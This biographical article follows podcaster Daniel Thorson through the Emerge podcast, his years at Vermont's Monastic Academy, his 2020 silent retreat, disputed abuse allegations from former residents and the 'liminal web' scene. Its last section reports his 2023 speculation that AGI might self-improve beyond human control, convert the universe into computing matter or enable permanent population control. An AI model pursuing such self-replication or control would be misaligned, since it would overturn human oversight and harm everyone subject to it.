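# Daniel Thorson: the Emerge podcast, monastic training and later work

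## From Occupy Wall Street to the Emerge podcast, to 2019

Daniel Thorson is an American podcaster, meditation practitioner, coach and essayist. Until January 2025 he hosted *Emerge: Making Sense of What's Next*, an interview podcast about cultural change and inner life, and he trained for about six years at the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist residential centre in Vermont. Outside those circles, people mostly know him for a tweet he posted in May 2020, asking whether he had missed anything during a 75-day silent retreat that had begun as the pandemic did. The Do Lectures' *Daniel Thorson*, a speaker biography from 2026, credits him with more than 20,000 hours of meditation, a figure that presumably comes from him.

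The same caution applies to most of what follows about his twenties. It comes from short biographies that podcast hosts and event organisers published years later, probably using details from Thorson himself.

### Occupy, the meditation centre and Buddhist Geeks

Thorson, class of 2009, studied philosophy at Hobart and William Smith Colleges in upstate New York. Bethany Snyder writes in *The Man Who (Almost) Missed the Pandemic*, a profile for the colleges' magazine, that he was also on the debate team.

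Thorson next appears publicly as an organiser with Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement against inequality and the power of finance that set up camp in a Manhattan park in September 2011. New Republic of the Heart's *Daniel Thorson*, a guest biography, places him with the movement in New York City but leaves out what he organised and for how long. It also lists him as helping to start Boulder Flood Relief in Colorado in 2013 and as founding an unnamed mindfulness education company.

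Thorson took up meditation at around the same time. In Life Itself's *A Conversation with Daniel Thorson*, the entrepreneur and Zen practitioner Rufus Pollock interviewed him about those years, and the notes mention a period living at a Goenka centre. Their summary puts the centre before Occupy but gives no dates for either. S. N. Goenka was a Burmese-born teacher who spread a form of vipassana, the close observation of bodily sensation, through free, silent ten-day courses, which people living at his centres usually help to run. Pollock's subtitle, "From Alienation to Emerge", suggests that Thorson describes feeling cut off, looking for meaning, and finding some of it through meditation and protest.

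Thorson then worked at Buddhist Geeks, a podcast and wider project about what happens to Buddhist practice in a culture of computers and networks. His biographies don't specify his role. Vince Horn, a computer engineering dropout, co-founded the project in his twenties, when he also spent a full year in silent retreat. At Buddhist Geeks, according to New Republic of the Heart, Thorson became fascinated by how public conversations "can catalyze cultural transformation". That is a large claim to make for a podcast, and the biography gives no example of it happening, but the belief explains why someone with Thorson's history would see starting an interview show as a continuation of activism.

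### When the show began

None of these biographies dates the first episode of Emerge, and the estimates one can draw from them differ by several years.

Sources imply different start dates for *Emerge*. In the podcast's farewell notes of January 2025, Thorson looked back on "more than a decade of exploring" the edges of culture and consciousness. The Do Lectures turned this into a decade of hosting the podcast, which would put its start in about 2015. But when Thorson was a guest on New Republic of the Heart's *Curiosity Meets Curiosity Meets Care* in July 2020, the accompanying biography described a "2-3 year journey" of inquiry on *Emerge*, which points to a start in 2017 or 2018.

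Judging by the episode numbers, the later date is more likely. The final episode of *Emerge* is number 122. In Thorson's list, 50 episodes date from 24 June 2019 or later, which leaves 72 before then if the numbering is complete. He was releasing roughly one a week in the summer of 2019. At that pace, the podcast would have started in February 2018; at one a fortnight, it would have started in the autumn of 2016. A start in early 2015 would mean a gap of about three weeks between episodes, which is possible but fits poorly with the 2020 account.

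The earliest episode with a firm date is an interview with the meditation teacher Rob Burbea from 23 July 2018. Thorson thanked him for "coming back on the show", but this doesn't quite prove an earlier release, because he also explained that their first recording had connection problems and that he had held it back. In the same introduction he said he had already hosted many conversations on Emerge, so the show was well under way by that summer. Loomio's *Richard Bartlett talks Occupy, Collective Intelligence, Teal, Scuttlebutt & Solarpunk* (2018) confirms that the full title was in use by November.

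The podcast most likely began in 2017 or early 2018, and the "decade" probably includes Thorson's earlier exploration, some of it at Buddhist Geeks. His farewell sentence is consistent with this because it refers to years of exploration, not years of broadcasting. It is unclear whether the show ever had another name or format.

Jonathan Rowson (2022), in *Now that you've found the others what are you going to do?*, describes a European project also called Emerge, which three organisations in Stockholm, Berlin and London started in 2018. They had noticed people in media, education, technology, politics and the arts who seemed to share a sensibility that none of those fields could account for. Thorson's podcast had its page under the same site name as the European project. It is uncertain how the two came to be connected and which used the name first.

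### The premise

Civilization Emerging's *Utopia or Bust*, a page about one of the 2019 episodes, preserves the show's own description. According to this description, societies are fragmenting, political and social norms are giving way, and companies and politicians fight over everyone's attention while a privileged few do very well. Meanwhile, "a new story of what it means to be human is quietly taking shape". Two questions for listeners follow: how to avoid a meaningless life, and what their own responsibility is at such a moment.

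This assumes that a new story exists and is on its way, which is perhaps the claim that most needs an argument. Thorson gave a narrower account on air in 2018, when he told Burbea that one of the show's topics was the relationship between psychological well-being and social and political transformation. That account is easier to examine and fits the guests better.

Thorson's guests came from different fields. Richard Bartlett, a co-founder of the group decision-making tool Loomio, discussed Occupy Wall Street, Thorson's own starting point, as "bootstrapping collective intelligence". The productivity writer Tiago Forte talked about using design thinking for self-improvement and about how knowledge work is changing, according to Forte Labs' *Listen to my conversation with Daniel Thorson on the Emerge podcast*. The psychologist Douglas Tataryn taught an emotion-clearing technique built around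 nine "core feelings", and argued that unfelt emotion interferes with concentration in meditation.

Emerge led at least one listener to *Deep Adaptation*, a paper by the academic Jem Bendell that told readers to prepare for climate-driven social collapse. The blogger who wrote Open Thinkering's *Everyone has an eschatology* found the podcast through an episode with the technologist Vinay Gupta and heard Bendell on it in 2019. The blogger downloaded the paper as soon as Bendell's episode ended and read it some time later.

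### What Thorson asked Rob Burbea

The fullest record of Thorson's early interviewing is the transcript of the July 2018 episode, *A Spiritual Paradigm for the Infinite Game* (Thorson and Burbea, 2018). The conversation begins with Burbea's break with his own tradition, Insight Meditation, the Western movement that adapted mindfulness practice from Theravada Buddhism. He had been the resident teacher at Gaia House, an English retreat centre.

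Burbea's argument has three steps. First, he takes from one of his teachers, the monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu, the idea that the mind fabricates both the self and the world it perceives, and that a meditator can learn to fabricate less. Thanissaro, as Burbea tells it, ranks the unfabricated state above the ordinary world, but Burbea dropped this ranking. Second, he holds that all perception involves some "way of looking", a mixture of attitude and assumption. Most Insight teachers treat calm, mindful attention as an exception that shows things as they are, but Burbea considers it another way of looking. Third, if no way of looking gives access to a final reality, a meditator is free to cultivate those in which the world appears sacred, including work with images and inner figures. He called the result Soulmaking Dharma.

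James Hillman, an American Jungian psychologist, pushed Burbea in this direction. Hillman had published a book of conversations with Michael Ventura, *We've Had a Hundred Years of Psychotherapy – and the World's Getting Worse*. Burbea took from it the complaint that therapy draws people's attention to their private histories and away from the social and environmental conditions that are also making them ill. He thought the meditation world did the same.

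Thorson responded that Western culture had been in dialogue with what he jokingly called "the spiritual industrial complex" for some sixty years, and it wasn't clear to him that this had produced people able to do the political work the world needed. He also kept hearing spiritually minded activists say that you can change the world only to the degree that you have healed yourself. When Burbea said he wasn't sure what the question was, Thorson asked how spiritual practice could be rethought so that another sixty years of it would make a real difference to the outer world.

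Burbea said he did not have the answer, and doubted that his own teaching would guarantee a better outcome. The people it attracted might already have been devoted to both activism and inner work. The same problem applies to any school, podcast or monastery that attracts committed people. Looking at its graduates won't show whether the training had any effect, because they were committed when they arrived.

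He was more confident about where other paths go wrong. Many, he argued, lead towards an experience of oneness, which brings equanimity, because if everything is one, the death of a particular forest matters less. He valued those experiences but thought them incomplete. He also complained that Buddhism offers a very narrow range of figures to imitate. It has the Buddha sitting still with his eyes closed, but no warrior, lover or "raging one", so a practitioner who feels fury at the state of the planet concludes that it can't be spiritual.

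Thorson returned to the subject of healing, saying that where activists and meditators did meet in the United States, the conversation tended to narrow to the idea that everyone must deal with their trauma first. Hardly anyone, he said, examined what "healing" meant. Burbea traced this habit to the root of Buddhism, the Four Noble Truths, which concern suffering and release from it. People easily read that as *my* suffering and *my* release. He added that therapists and meditation teachers tend to explain a person by the past and seldom ask what the person is being called towards. He was willing to keep the word "healing" if it covered how the whole world appears to someone, but he considered healing confined to "me and my past" partial.

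Thorson asked good questions and persisted when his first attempt failed, but he was much less critical of Burbea's answers. He did not ask how anyone would find out whether imaginal practice makes better activists, or what stops someone who is free to choose among ways of looking from choosing a comforting one. He announced only once that he would push back, and that was against Burbea's modesty. Thorson had told listeners in the introduction that the work was a paradigm shift for human consciousness, while Burbea held that no one person or view has the answer.

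### Sensemaking, metacrisis, metamodernism

Three words recur in the show's notes, and by the middle of 2019 Thorson was using them with little explanation.

In this scene, sensemaking means the shared effort to understand a confusing world well enough to act in it. Euvie Ivanova and Mike Gilliland of the Future Thinkers podcast came on the show in September 2019 to discuss why sensemaking was "broken for so many people" and how to recognise when one's own had been corrupted. A month earlier, Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on catastrophic risk, had spoken of pollution in the "epistemic commons", the stock of information that everyone relies on and anyone can pollute. The philosopher Bayo Akomolafe had offered a dissenting view in July, when he talked about why "we cannot 'out-think the crisis'" and why urgent times call for slowing down. His view sat uneasily with the podcast's title,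 which includes the words "making sense".

The metacrisis is the idea that ecological, technological, political and spiritual crises share underlying causes. Thorson's guests often agreed that it existed but disagreed about what kind of crisis it was. Zak Stein, a philosopher of education, sees it as fundamentally an educational crisis. In the episode of 24 June 2019, which Thorson recorded at Stein's house in northern Vermont, Stein distinguished education from schooling and asked what could prepare people for a future that nobody can predict. The discussion raised the question of what a human being is, and Stein returned that September to argue that nobody can design an education without answering it.

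In July 2019 Joe Edelman, a designer and social scientist, argued for designing social systems around human values, and said that people should learn to name their values as precisely as they name their goals. He considered values "anti-rivalrous", meaning that one person's having them leaves more for others, and he saw the breakdown of existing systems as a chance to redesign them. Jeremy Lent, author of *The Patterning Instinct*, used his episode of Emerge to trace the present world to the success of certain cognitive patterns, and proposed that changing our metaphors can change reality. Schmachtenberger spoke of three "generator functions" behind existential risk, and of technology that gives its owners an advantage over rivals while wearing down the natural systems that everybody depends on.

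These accounts may be compatible. But if people are supposed to use the idea of the metacrisis to decide where to intervene, it matters a good deal whether the root cause is schooling, institutional design, metaphor or competition, and the term doesn't specify which.

Metamodernism is a cultural outlook meant to combine modern confidence in progress with postmodern doubt. Stein's episode illustrates this, because he wanted a metamodern future for education and worried about the postmodern erosion of "teacherly authority". Modern schooling relies on trust in the teacher's knowledge, and postmodern critics ask whose interests that knowledge serves. Metamodernists hope to restore teachers' authority among students who have absorbed this criticism. The label was not yet settled. Shortly before the Stein interview, Thorson recorded an episode of Emerge with Jason Snyder and Jared Janes of the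 Both/And podcast, and its notes refer to an emerging "metamodern/metasystematic/metarational" subculture. The three also discussed how to disagree skilfully, and podcasting as a spiritual practice.

### Deciding to move to a monastery

Thorson had by then decided to move to a monastery. On 3 March 2019 he talked about what making that decision was like on Genuinely Useful (2019), a podcast hosted by the musician Abe Vandenberg. They also discussed recording conversations for public release, metamodernism, and adapting to the idea of climate change, and Vandenberg pointed listeners to Thorson's essay *An Invitation to Emerge*. About a year later, introducing a second interview, Genuinely Useful's *What Does This Do For My Soul?*, Vandenberg confirmed that Thorson had been preparing for the Monastic Academy when they first spoke.

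The Academy advertised itself as a place that produces "wise, powerful, and loving leaders" for social and environmental peace. The previous summer, Thorson had asked Burbea about a form of practice that makes people capable of work in the outer world, and it seems reasonable to connect the two. He told Snyder in 2020 that he had gone to the Academy partly because he suspected that something like COVID-19 would happen, and that he wanted to become a person who could meet a calamity without adding "to the insanity". He said this after the pandemic had arrived, so hindsight may have shaped his account of his motives in March 2019, though the talk of climate change in Vandenberg's interview suggests that disaster was already on his mind.

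## Residence at the Monastic Academy, from 2019

Thorson probably moved to the Monastic Academy in the spring or early summer of 2019. He was still preparing for the move in March, and by June he was recording at Zak Stein's house in the same part of Vermont. Thorson was living and working at the Academy when Vandenberg interviewed him again for Genuinely Useful, about a year after their first conversation.

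### The Academy and its teacher

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, or MAPLE, is in Lowell, a small town in northern Vermont. In the summer of 2020, its executive director, Peter Park, told Meghan Wayland of the *Barton Chronicle*, a local newspaper, that it grew out of the Center for Mindful Learning, a non-sectarian programme for teaching mindfulness in public schools. Over the years, he said, the focus had shifted to nine-month intensives and then to residency, and the organisation had previously been based in Burlington and Johnson. It had fifteen residents and five apprentices at the time, mostly in their twenties and thirties. Park said this was because younger people are less likely to have children or a mortgage.

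In Vandenberg's words, the leaders it means to train would be "an unstoppable force". Thorson discussed the reasoning behind this aim as a guest on The Technosocial Institute's *Awakened Leaders and Systems Change with Daniel Thorson*. On this view, systems that are destroying themselves have shaped the minds people bring to today's problems, so nobody can change the systems without also changing the person. This offers an answer to the question he had asked Burbea in 2018 about how spiritual practice could affect the outer world. But a monastery is also a system, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to form freer minds than a university or a company does.

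The Academy's curriculum relies mostly on the *Daśabhūmika Sūtra*, according to Developmental Spaces' directory entry *Monastic Academy*. This Mahayana Buddhist scripture describes the ten stages that a bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings, passes through to become a Buddha. Developmental Spaces considers the model much more rigorous, in many ways, than other approaches to personal development it has come across.

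Soryu Forall is the head teacher. As a teenager he entered a Rinzai Zen monastery, where the Japanese master Shodo Harada ordained him, according to a biography that readers quoted in the discussion under *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* (2025), an essay by a former resident who writes as Herschel. The discussion includes some dispute about his formal standing. Zen teachers usually claim authority through dharma transmission, in which a recognised teacher acknowledges a student's awakening. The tradition traces this chain of teachers back to the Buddha. Ordination requires much less. A Zen practitioner who had met Forall several times wrote that, as far as he knew, Forall had some permission to teach but had never received transmission. Herschel replied that plenty of Western lay teachers also lack it, and understood Forall's permission to have come from the meditation teacher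 Shinzen Young. Without transmission, a newcomer has to judge Forall by what he says and does.

Forall later turned to artificial intelligence. Annie Lowrey profiled him for *The Atlantic* in 2023. According to the summary of the French edition, *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"*, he hoped to change the technology's course by creating an "enlightened AI". In 2020, though, the dangers Thorson discussed with Wayland were economic crisis, pandemics and climate change.

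### Staff work and daily life

Thorson got up at four every morning. The Academy's day included chanting from 4:40, meditation from 5:30 to 6:30, breakfast at 7:30, lunch at 12:30, and a second meditation from 7:00 to 8:30 in the evening, all open to local visitors. He spent most of the hours in between working, in return for room and board. Snyder reports that Thorson designed and developed the curriculum. Thorson told Wayland that he handled fundraising, outreach, building projects and keeping the kitchen stocked, alone or with others, and that he had never worked harder in his life. He was both a monastic, as podcast hosts tended to call him, and a staff member, as newspapers tended to call him.

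Thorson wanted to meet a calamity calmly. He put this more strongly to Wayland, saying that he had lived his life "knowing a crisis was going to happen" and that this was why he meditated. He said meditation lets people give up their demands about how the world should be so that they can "show up for the world as it is". He spoke of the Academy as a way to resist the current system and build institutions that could replace it, and he didn't regard meditation as a retreat from politics. An Occupy organiser might have described the camp in Zuccotti Park in similar terms.

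### The solitary retreat of 2020

Most of Thorson's retreats at the Academy lasted a week or two. A much longer one began on Friday 13 March 2020, according to InsideHook's *A Vermont Man Just Rejoined Society After a 75-Day Silent Retreat* (2020), two days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It lasted 75 days according to the *New York Times* profile and 73 according to another interviewer, but Thorson came out two days before George Floyd was killed on 25 May, which makes it about 71.

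Thorson told Wayland that he had followed the virus since well before it reached the United States, and had warned the staff and residents that it was spreading exponentially and would eventually reach them. Once the retreat started, he tried to put it out of his mind. He told Snyder that he could neither act nor find out more, so dwelling on it would only have produced worry "that wouldn't help anybody".

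He stayed in a cabin without electronics or news. Every day he meditated, exercised, walked in the woods, and read Buddhist texts, some of them a thousand years old. Wayland writes that there was no talking at all. In Snyder's profile, Thorson says only that he spoke to nobody about anything related to current events, which does not rule out the short conversations about practice that meditation teachers often hold with people on long retreats.

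The cabin had no toilet or kitchen, so he walked to the main building every day, where he saw that people had started wearing masks and keeping their distance. Food and mail kept arriving and the power stayed on, so he reasonably concluded that the supply lines were intact. These signs gave him some idea of what to expect, but he couldn't learn much from them about the scale of the pandemic. By the time he was giving interviews, more than 100,000 Americans had died and some 42 million had filed for unemployment.

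In Snyder's profile, Thorson is grateful to have avoided the public's "intensification of anxiety". He told Jonny Miller, who interviewed him for the podcast now called *The Inner Frontier*, that the retreat was the most profound experience of his life. It also included, in Miller's words, "some brushes with insanity", from which Thorson emerged with hard-won insights. Miller was a sympathetic host who had just come back from a ten-day retreat at the Academy that Thorson had persuaded him to try. Thorson evidently had anxiety of his own during the retreat, which the press coverage makes sound like a long rest from the news.

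### "Did I miss anything?"

When he came out, Thorson tweeted that he was back from 75 days in silence and asked, "Did I miss anything?" According to Wayland, he meant it as a joke for his hundred or so followers, though that number seems low for the host of an established podcast. *The New York Times* published a profile by Ellen Barry that called him "a latter-day Rip Van Winkle", after the Washington Irving character who sleeps through the American Revolution, and newspapers in other countries picked up the story. Park, who had also sat in silence for 75 days at around the same time, hadn't tweeted, and no newspaper wrote about him.

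Online, Thorson was struck by how completely the pandemic had displaced other subjects. "Everything else is gone," he told Barry. He could find nothing about the election, and he wondered what had become of the Australian wildfires and Brexit. It also saddened him that the pandemic had become partisan. In petrol stations and grocery shops he kept forgetting to stand back from people because, he said, he had not "installed the Covid operating system". Months later he used the same metaphor when he admitted to Snyder that he hadn't fully learned the new etiquette.

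The attention soon became a burden. InsideHook, citing Barry's profile, reports that he felt like "an oddity, a curiosity", whom callers expected to say something profound about the times. He began to limit his hours on the phone. Strangers online called him a spoiled white man who had gone off to the mountains while others suffered. He found the picture of an oblivious millennial grating, partly because he had spent three years discussing this sort of breakdown on *Emerge*. He said he had met similar hostility at Occupy.

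Thorson argued that the Academy had done what it was supposed to do. Residents cut each other's hair, cooked for each other and looked after each other, so the pandemic affected them less, and this "proves the model works". He wanted more such places, open to anyone, and pointed to the Academy's scholarships and its free board for people who made long commitments. His argument is partly convincing, because twenty people who already live together in the countryside do have an easier lockdown than someone alone in a city flat. But the reassuring signs he had noticed from his retreat, such as food, power and post, all depended on people outside the Academy who were still going to work. The spring of 2020 showed that a small community could cope while the systems around it kept working, which is a milder test than the collapse he had been preparing for.

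Snyder asked Thorson what advice he had for people in isolation. He suggested spending 15 to 30 minutes a day attending to feelings in the belly, solar plexus, heart and throat, and letting them be there. He also recommended having the conversations that feel hardest. The daily exercise is an early version of what he later taught as a coach.

### Putting *Emerge* on hold

In July 2020 Thorson talked to Terry Patten, who hosted the podcast of A New Republic of the Heart, about what sudden fame had been like. In his notes, Patten described the conversation as "on the threshold". Thorson's intellectual sensemaking on *Emerge* had "crystalized", and he was turning to more dedicated practice and to the question of how to love and care for the people around him. They discussed whether a way of being might heal the world inadvertently, through a shift so basic that it would resolve many problems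 at once. The idea is very hard to test, but it is attractive for someone who has interviewed many theorists, each with a different root cause for the metacrisis, because it would make choosing between them unnecessary.

Thorson then recorded a nineteen-minute episode of Emerge to announce that he was pausing the show to devote himself more fully to his "work and training at the Monastic Academy". He asked listeners who wanted to support this to do so through Patreon, a site for regular donations. He also recommended Jamie Bristow and Rosie Bell's *Mindfulness: Developing Agency in Urgent Times* and an essay on "spiritual colonialism" by Vinay Gupta, a former guest.

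The episode's listing has no date, but the reading shows that Thorson can't have recorded the announcement before 2020, when Bristow and Bell's report came out. The conversation with Patten suggests that he was close to the decision that July, so he probably recorded it in the second half of the year. *Emerge* later resumed and ran for several more years.

The publicity may have been part of the reason for the pause, but Thorson had committed to the Academy before the tweet, and by mid-June he had already promised it two more years.

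### Criticism by former residents

In December 2021 Shekinah Alegra, a former apprentice at OAK, the Academy's branch in California, alleged in *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members* that OAK's executive director had sexually assaulted her. She wrote that the organisation then excluded her from its discussions, pressed her to sign a letter describing the relationship as consensual, and gave her 24 hours to leave. She posted a link to her account on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI from which, she wrote, the Academy recruits. She did not name the director, but he identified himself in *Gracefully correcting uncalibrated shame* (2022). He disputes the accusation.

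Alegra's complaint went beyond one person. She described ten years of negligence and of emotional, psychological and spiritual abuse, and held Forall and the board ultimately responsible. She argued that the programme's design was partly to blame, because it put inexperienced people in charge of a nonprofit while they were going through intensive psychological and spiritual training. This made mistakes likely and left few people in a state to catch them. She also said that nobody had told apprentices about the risks before asking them to sign liability waivers. She wanted an outside investigation, with Forall stepping down while it took place.

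A resident who answered in the thread agreed that OAK and MAPLE had "messed up in some big ways". Staff had sent Alegra an agreement that lacked the clause against romantic or sexual contact between trainees, and the branches had no consistent admissions procedure. The resident wrote that OAK had since closed, that its director had lost his position, and that the Academy was collecting surveys and stories from former trainees. Another resident, who stressed that this was a personal view, understood that the leaders in Vermont had wanted the signed letter only to make sure that the relationship was consensual, and had not intended any pressure. Alegra replied that she had felt extremely pressured. She regarded the Academy's own response to her letter as a denial of responsibility, and doubted that an internal survey would produce honest answers. She was surely right about the survey, since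 the people with the worst experiences of an institution are the least likely to confide in it.

Herschel's 2025 essay is harder to place on either side. Herschel lived at the Academy from 2019 to 2021, overlapping with Thorson's time there, and later worked for it again. Herschel thinks that most critics judge the Academy by secular standards it never accepted. Sleep deprivation, intensive indoctrination and heavy demands from an abbot are common in monasteries of many traditions, and those traditions occasionally produce people of exceptional virtue. As Herschel understands it, the Academy hopes to produce such people and have them confront the risk of human extinction. If the stakes are that high, some harm to volunteers might be acceptable, as it is in special forces training.

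Herschel then concludes that the Academy isn't succeeding. Herschel estimates that it traumatises nearly all its members at least slightly, although most arrive with trauma and leave about as badly off as before or a little better. Herschel also says that dissent is hard to sustain there and that the advanced students seem lopsided. One reader objected that the plan had never made sense, because people who inspire others have seldom learned to at a school for it, and a group of virtuous monastics would have no particular power or skill to affect anything. Herschel answered that many religious leaders did train in established institutions, but did not defend the Academy's plan as a whole.

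The two former trainees disagree about consent. Herschel calls the Academy "pretty careful" about informing people before they join, while Alegra says she heard nothing about the dangers. Both may be accurately describing what they saw, one mainly in Vermont and the other in California. Thorson does not appear to have commented publicly on Alegra's letter or the Academy's answer to it.

### Departure and practice totals

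It is uncertain when Thorson left. The two years he promised in June 2020 would have kept him there until mid-2022. His Do Lectures biography credits him with six years of monastic training, which would have ended in 2025 if they ran unbroken from 2019. But the biography doesn't place all six years at the Academy, and he may be counting time he spent living at a Goenka centre when he was younger. He most likely left between mid-2022 and 2025.

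The 20,000 hours of meditation in the same biography include two years of cumulative silence. The two years are plausible. One week of retreat a month for six years comes to about 500 days, the solitary retreat of 2020 brings that to roughly 575, and some of his retreats lasted two weeks. The total of 20,000 hours is harder to account for. If he meditated for twelve hours a day through two years of silence, and for the two and a half hours on the Academy's public timetable during the other four, the total would be about 12,400. The remaining 7,600 would have to come from private practice and from the years before and after, at about two hours a day for a decade. That is possible for someone who took up meditation in his early twenties, but this is an estimate, and nobody has published a log.

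Hosts have described Thorson's hours of meditation more loosely. While he was still a monastic, the novelist Manda Scott introduced him on her podcast Accidental Gods as having spent "tens of thousands of hours in meditation". Taken literally, this would mean he had reached his 2026 total years earlier.

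## The liminal web, Emerge's later episodes and AI, 2021 to 2025

*Emerge* returned on 28 June 2021, nine months after Thorson announced the pause, but episodes never came out as often as before. Thorson lists 24 for the next three and a half years, and five of those were first recorded for other audiences, including a lecture by Forall. The subjects moved from theory towards practice. Guests talked about attachment, trauma and Circling, an exercise where people sit together and describe what they notice in themselves and each other. In 2022 the coach Steve March discussed moving from self-improvement to "self-unfoldment", a word close to the one Thorson now uses for his own coaching.

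### Lightfoot's map

Five months after the podcast returned, Joe Lightfoot named the scene around it in *The Liminal Web* (2021). He wrote that he seemed to have "unofficially joined" this subculture, and suggested as a rule of thumb that you belong to it if at least thirty per cent of your intellectual media comes from it. Second Renaissance, a project that documents the same scene, quotes his fuller definition, which includes thinkers, writers, theorists, podcasters, videographers and community builders whose perspectives overlap heavily, as well as the people and communities who respond to their ideas. "Liminal" means standing at or on both sides of a threshold. Lightfoot chose the word because he thought everyone in the scene was trying to help a new, regenerative culture into the world while caring for the old one as it died.

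Lightfoot published lists and infographics with the essay and updated it in April 2023. Second Renaissance's *The Liminal Web*, a catalogue entry for the map, reports finding no inclusion criteria. Without them the definition is somewhat circular, since a podcaster belongs if people who belong listen to him. Second Renaissance (2020) had already tried to explain who belonged to the "sensemaking" ecosystem, pointing to a collective outlook and a habit of seeing the world as one whole. Life Itself published its own directory at about the same time as Lightfoot's map, after talking to him.

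JonahW's *The Liminal Web: A Technological View*, an essay on Second Renaissance's forum, dates the liminal web to between 2015 and 2020 and places *Emerge* at its centre, along with Future Thinkers, The Jim Rutt Show, The Stoa and Rebel Wisdom. Thorson kept to the ordinary recorded podcast, while The Stoa and Rebel Wisdom held group video calls that their audiences could join.

### Did Thorson father it?

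In *My fan letter to Emerge*, James (2025) wrote, "In my mind, Daniel basically fathered the Liminal Web." James writes the newsletter of Intentional Society, an online membership community, and was about to host Thorson the next day at Limicon, a gathering of the network. He credits *Emerge* with guiding him into the scene more than any other single source, though Both/And and The Stoa also mattered a good deal to him. He says he has since come to trust many of the people named on the episode list, and some are friends.

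This is one grateful listener's account of his own route, but Thorson did send listeners from one thinker to the next. If the liminal web consists of overlapping audiences, he was helping to make it. He was doing this by 2018, and roughly every week in the summer of 2019.

Several other people also have a claim to have started the liminal web. The hosts of Future Thinkers already had their own show when they appeared on Thorson's. Schmachtenberger and the technology entrepreneur Jordan Hall supplied much of the theory. Ken Wilber was an earlier influence, with an integral theory that tries to unite science, spirituality and personal experience. Lightfoot supplied the name. The timing also weakens Thorson's claim. JonahW argues that the web took off during the COVID lockdowns, when reliable video calls let people form intellectual communities without meeting in person. *Emerge* was on hold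 for nine months of that period, and Thorson spent the first spring of the pandemic on retreat, so he missed a good part of the growth.

Newcomers didn't always discover the scene through Thorson. *The Sense-Making Web*, a sympathetic introduction on LessWrong, recommends starting with The Stoa, the website Metamoderna and a piece called *The War on Sensemaking*. Thorson seems to have been one of perhaps half a dozen early hosts who introduced the scene's members to each other, and the most important of them for some listeners.

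### What critics say of the scene

It is debatable whether this deserves credit. The systems-thinking blogger who reposted Lightfoot's opening paragraphs liked the essay but found much on his list shallow, insincere or "dangerous", and wondered whether jealousy was behind the reaction. In the comments on *The Sense-Making Web*, several LessWrong readers complained that they could not tell who the post was about. Another, who helped to run Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database, objected that people in the scene praised local community and talked about the future of governance but seldom interviewed anyone who had governed anything.

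The longest outside critique is an essay in the Catholic magazine America (2024) by a college teacher whose quieter male students admired Joe Rogan, Lex Fridman and Jordan Peterson. The essayist treats Schmachtenberger and Hall as a more mystical branch of the same phenomenon, and argues that anyone who speaks of a metacrisis claims to see a crisis more real than the ones in the news, which makes racism, sexism and ordinary politics look like distractions. Vinay Gupta, a former guest of Thorson's, met hostility and censorship when he tried to raise race and colonialism in discussions of Game B, the scene's term for a cooperative order that would replace today's competitive one. When the essayist asked, Hall agreed that nearly all his public conversation partners were men.

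Some of this applies to *Emerge*. Women speak in at least five of the 24 episodes after the return, a better record than Hall's, but most of the speakers are still men. Another of the essay's charges fits Thorson less well. David Fuller, who founded Rebel Wisdom and decided in 2022 to close it, warned that a broadcaster outside institutions depends on his audience, whose reactions gradually warp what he says. Thorson asked his listeners for donations, so he faced that pressure. But he released seven episodes a year, one of them on spirit possession, which doesn't suggest that he was chasing a large audience.

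People inside the scene shared the worry about talk. On Future Fossils' *What Good Is Conversation?*, Jonathan Rowson, Jason Snyder and three others met to discuss whether labels like "liminal web" were useful, and ended up asking whether it helped to spend so much time on crises when there was work to do. In *Making Sense about Making Sense of Sensemaking*, Kavanagh and Browne made fun of the talk, offering to "operate in 75 simultaneous paradigms". Peter Limberg of The Stoa joined Lightfoot and others in a death ritual for the liminal web, hoping it would live on without becoming something people could be members of.

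Thorson was moving in a similar direction. In June 2022, he and the technologist Gary Sheng offered what he called "friendly critiques" of the network. By April 2024, according to his published notes for his episode with Jane Weintraub, he was discussing local life as an antidote to abstraction. Between those dates, he took up a subject that let the scene apply its large theories to something more immediate.

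### The 2023 interview on AI

Manda Scott was shaken after hearing Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, on the podcast Bankless, and she asked Thorson to return to her own show, Accidental Gods, to explain. Their conversation, episode 193, *Giving Birth to an Alien Intelligence*, is undated, but they mention Apple's new headset and *Emerge* episodes from April and May, which suggests the summer of 2023. Thorson spoke from a cabin at the Monastic Academy, where he still lived, so he can't have left for good before then.

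Scott introduced him as her trusted voice, but he began by saying that he was not an expert and had no training in machine learning. What he knew came from many conversations, some with people building the systems. He doubted that anyone was an expert, since it was unclear whether even the builders understood what they were making. Later he said he had to "outsource" his sensemaking on the subject, and at the end he asked listeners to check his statements and tell him about any mistakes.

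Thorson acknowledged that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested term. He said people broadly understood it as the point at which AI becomes autonomous and improves itself, after which nobody can know what will happen. Scott described a machine designing its successor, which designs another, until within days the result is beyond human comprehension. Thorson agreed and compared this to the arrival of an alien whose intentions are unknown. He had also heard very intelligent people argue that AGI is impossible, and he found both sides persuasive.

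Scott pressed him on when AGI would arrive. He said several times that "nobody knows," then guessed that if people could build AGI at all, they would probably do it within 10 to 20 years because of the money and talent going into the attempt. Forecasters still disagree by decades, and some now expect AGI sooner than he did.

Thorson saw two forces behind AGI development. One was a race, in which the first company or nation to develop AGI "wins the game" and gets to set the values, if it can contain it. Theorists call this a multipolar trap, in which each competitor must keep doing something that harms everyone or lose to those who do. The other force was curiosity. He thought the race mattered more to executives, while the engineers he had met felt helpless to stop and mainly wanted to know whether AGI could be built.

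In his worst case, which he considered worse than nuclear annihilation, machines would copy themselves across the universe and turn everything into material for computing, and "there's nobody home", no awareness anywhere. He said people at least consume nature to serve life, while these machines would serve nothing that could feel. He also feared that a state or company would use AI to control a population so completely and permanently that nobody could escape. This second outcome was the one that most frightened his teacher, Forall.

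### What to align it with

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims and values people intend. Scott asked almost at once whose values those would be. Thorson answered that in practice the programmers will decide, and that most of them work in Silicon Valley and have ideological commitments of their own. He argued that they have no agreed values to give the machine because humanity has not solved what he called the human alignment problem, in that people don't know what they would align even themselves with. He took from Stein, whom he calls a mentor, the conclusion that because of AI, people can no longer postpone the question of which values are worth aligning with.

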